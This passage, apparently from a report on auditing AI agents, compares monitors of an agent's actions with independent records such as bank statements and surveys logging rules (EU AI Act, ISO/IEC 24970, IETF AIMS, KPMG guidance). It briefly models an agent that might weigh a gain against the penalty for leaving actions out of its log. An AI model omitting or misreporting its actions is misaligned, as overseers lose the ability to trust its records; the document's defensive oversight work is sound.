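With these numbers, the weaker monitor works best with blocks of three tasks and the stronger one with blocks of two, so better evidence allows earlier action. A bank's list is far stronger evidence than a monitoring model's warning, which is another reason to compare payments daily.

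The model is only a rough guide. Its formula leaves out the harm of restricting an honest agent after a false warning, and it describes an agent that weighs a gain against a penalty. Threatening a penalty has no effect on a harness that drops entries because of a programming error, so the company has to find and fix the error.

### What rules and guidance require

None of the rules or guidance described here requires or advises a company to compare an agent's log with a record that someone else keeps. Most concern the log itself, and several were still drafts in September 2026.

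| Text | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | The system can record events automatically |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard on AI system logging; final-draft stage in September 2026 | Not yet published |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard that covers logging; under approval in late September 2026 | Not yet published |
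| AIMS | Internet draft on the identity of AI agents, September 2026 | Tamper-evident audit records |
| KPMG's guide | Advice from an accounting firm, 2026 | Management asks whether logs exist and who reviews them |

#### The AI Act and the logging standards

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Some documents still give the old start date of August 2026, including Sharif's draft of 19 August 2026. Sharif also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but it is listed as a standard on logging in the project record that Zhao and colleagues cite. Companies that buy a logging product because it "maps to" these texts should check the vendor's list against the texts.

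Many agents won't fall under Article 12, since an agent that orders packing tape, for example, is unlikely to count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing them be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. A log of approval clicks doesn't prove that they can do either.

Zhao and colleagues could not read either logging standard, so it is unclear whether the standards will require a second record. They would like future guidance to make each company name a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely reconcile the two records.

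#### The Internet drafts

AIMS (AI Identity Management System) comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It seems to have grown out of a February draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), which applies existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. The working group can still change AIMS, and even its strictest requirements apply only to people who choose to implement it.

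AIMS is the most useful of these texts on approvals. According to Zhao and colleagues, it treats a click in the agent's own interface as insufficient without a supporting grant from the authorisation server. But the minimum log fields include the requested action and not its arguments, so a log could meet that minimum without naming an email's recipient. The draft also leaves each company to write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance.

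Sharif's draft, a separate proposal by one author, goes further on independence by recommending that a component other than the agent write the log once the agent has an officially issued identity. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before and after every action that changes something outside the agent. If the same company runs both the agent and the gateway, it may want to hide a mistake by either, so Sharif's argument that an independent component has no incentive to leave anything out is too optimistic in that case.

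#### Advice for accountants

KPMG advises companies to treat agents like users with special privileges, give them as little access as possible and make their actions traceable. It also lists questions for management about how far logs of an agent's key actions are available, and how the company keeps and reviews them. A company could answer all of these well and still have only the log that the agent's harness wrote.

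To check their vendors, many companies rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the service provider's controls that affect its customers' accounts. KPMG warns in its guide that a standard report may not cover the risks of agents that a vendor has added to its software. An auditor should therefore check whether the report's objectives and tests name those agents.

Companies that already reconcile their bank accounts will find a payment missing from the ledger whether a clerk or an agent made it, but someone still has to compare the agent's own log with the bank statement. Few companies are likely to have a similar routine for sent emails, changed customer records or deleted files, so most will need to build one.
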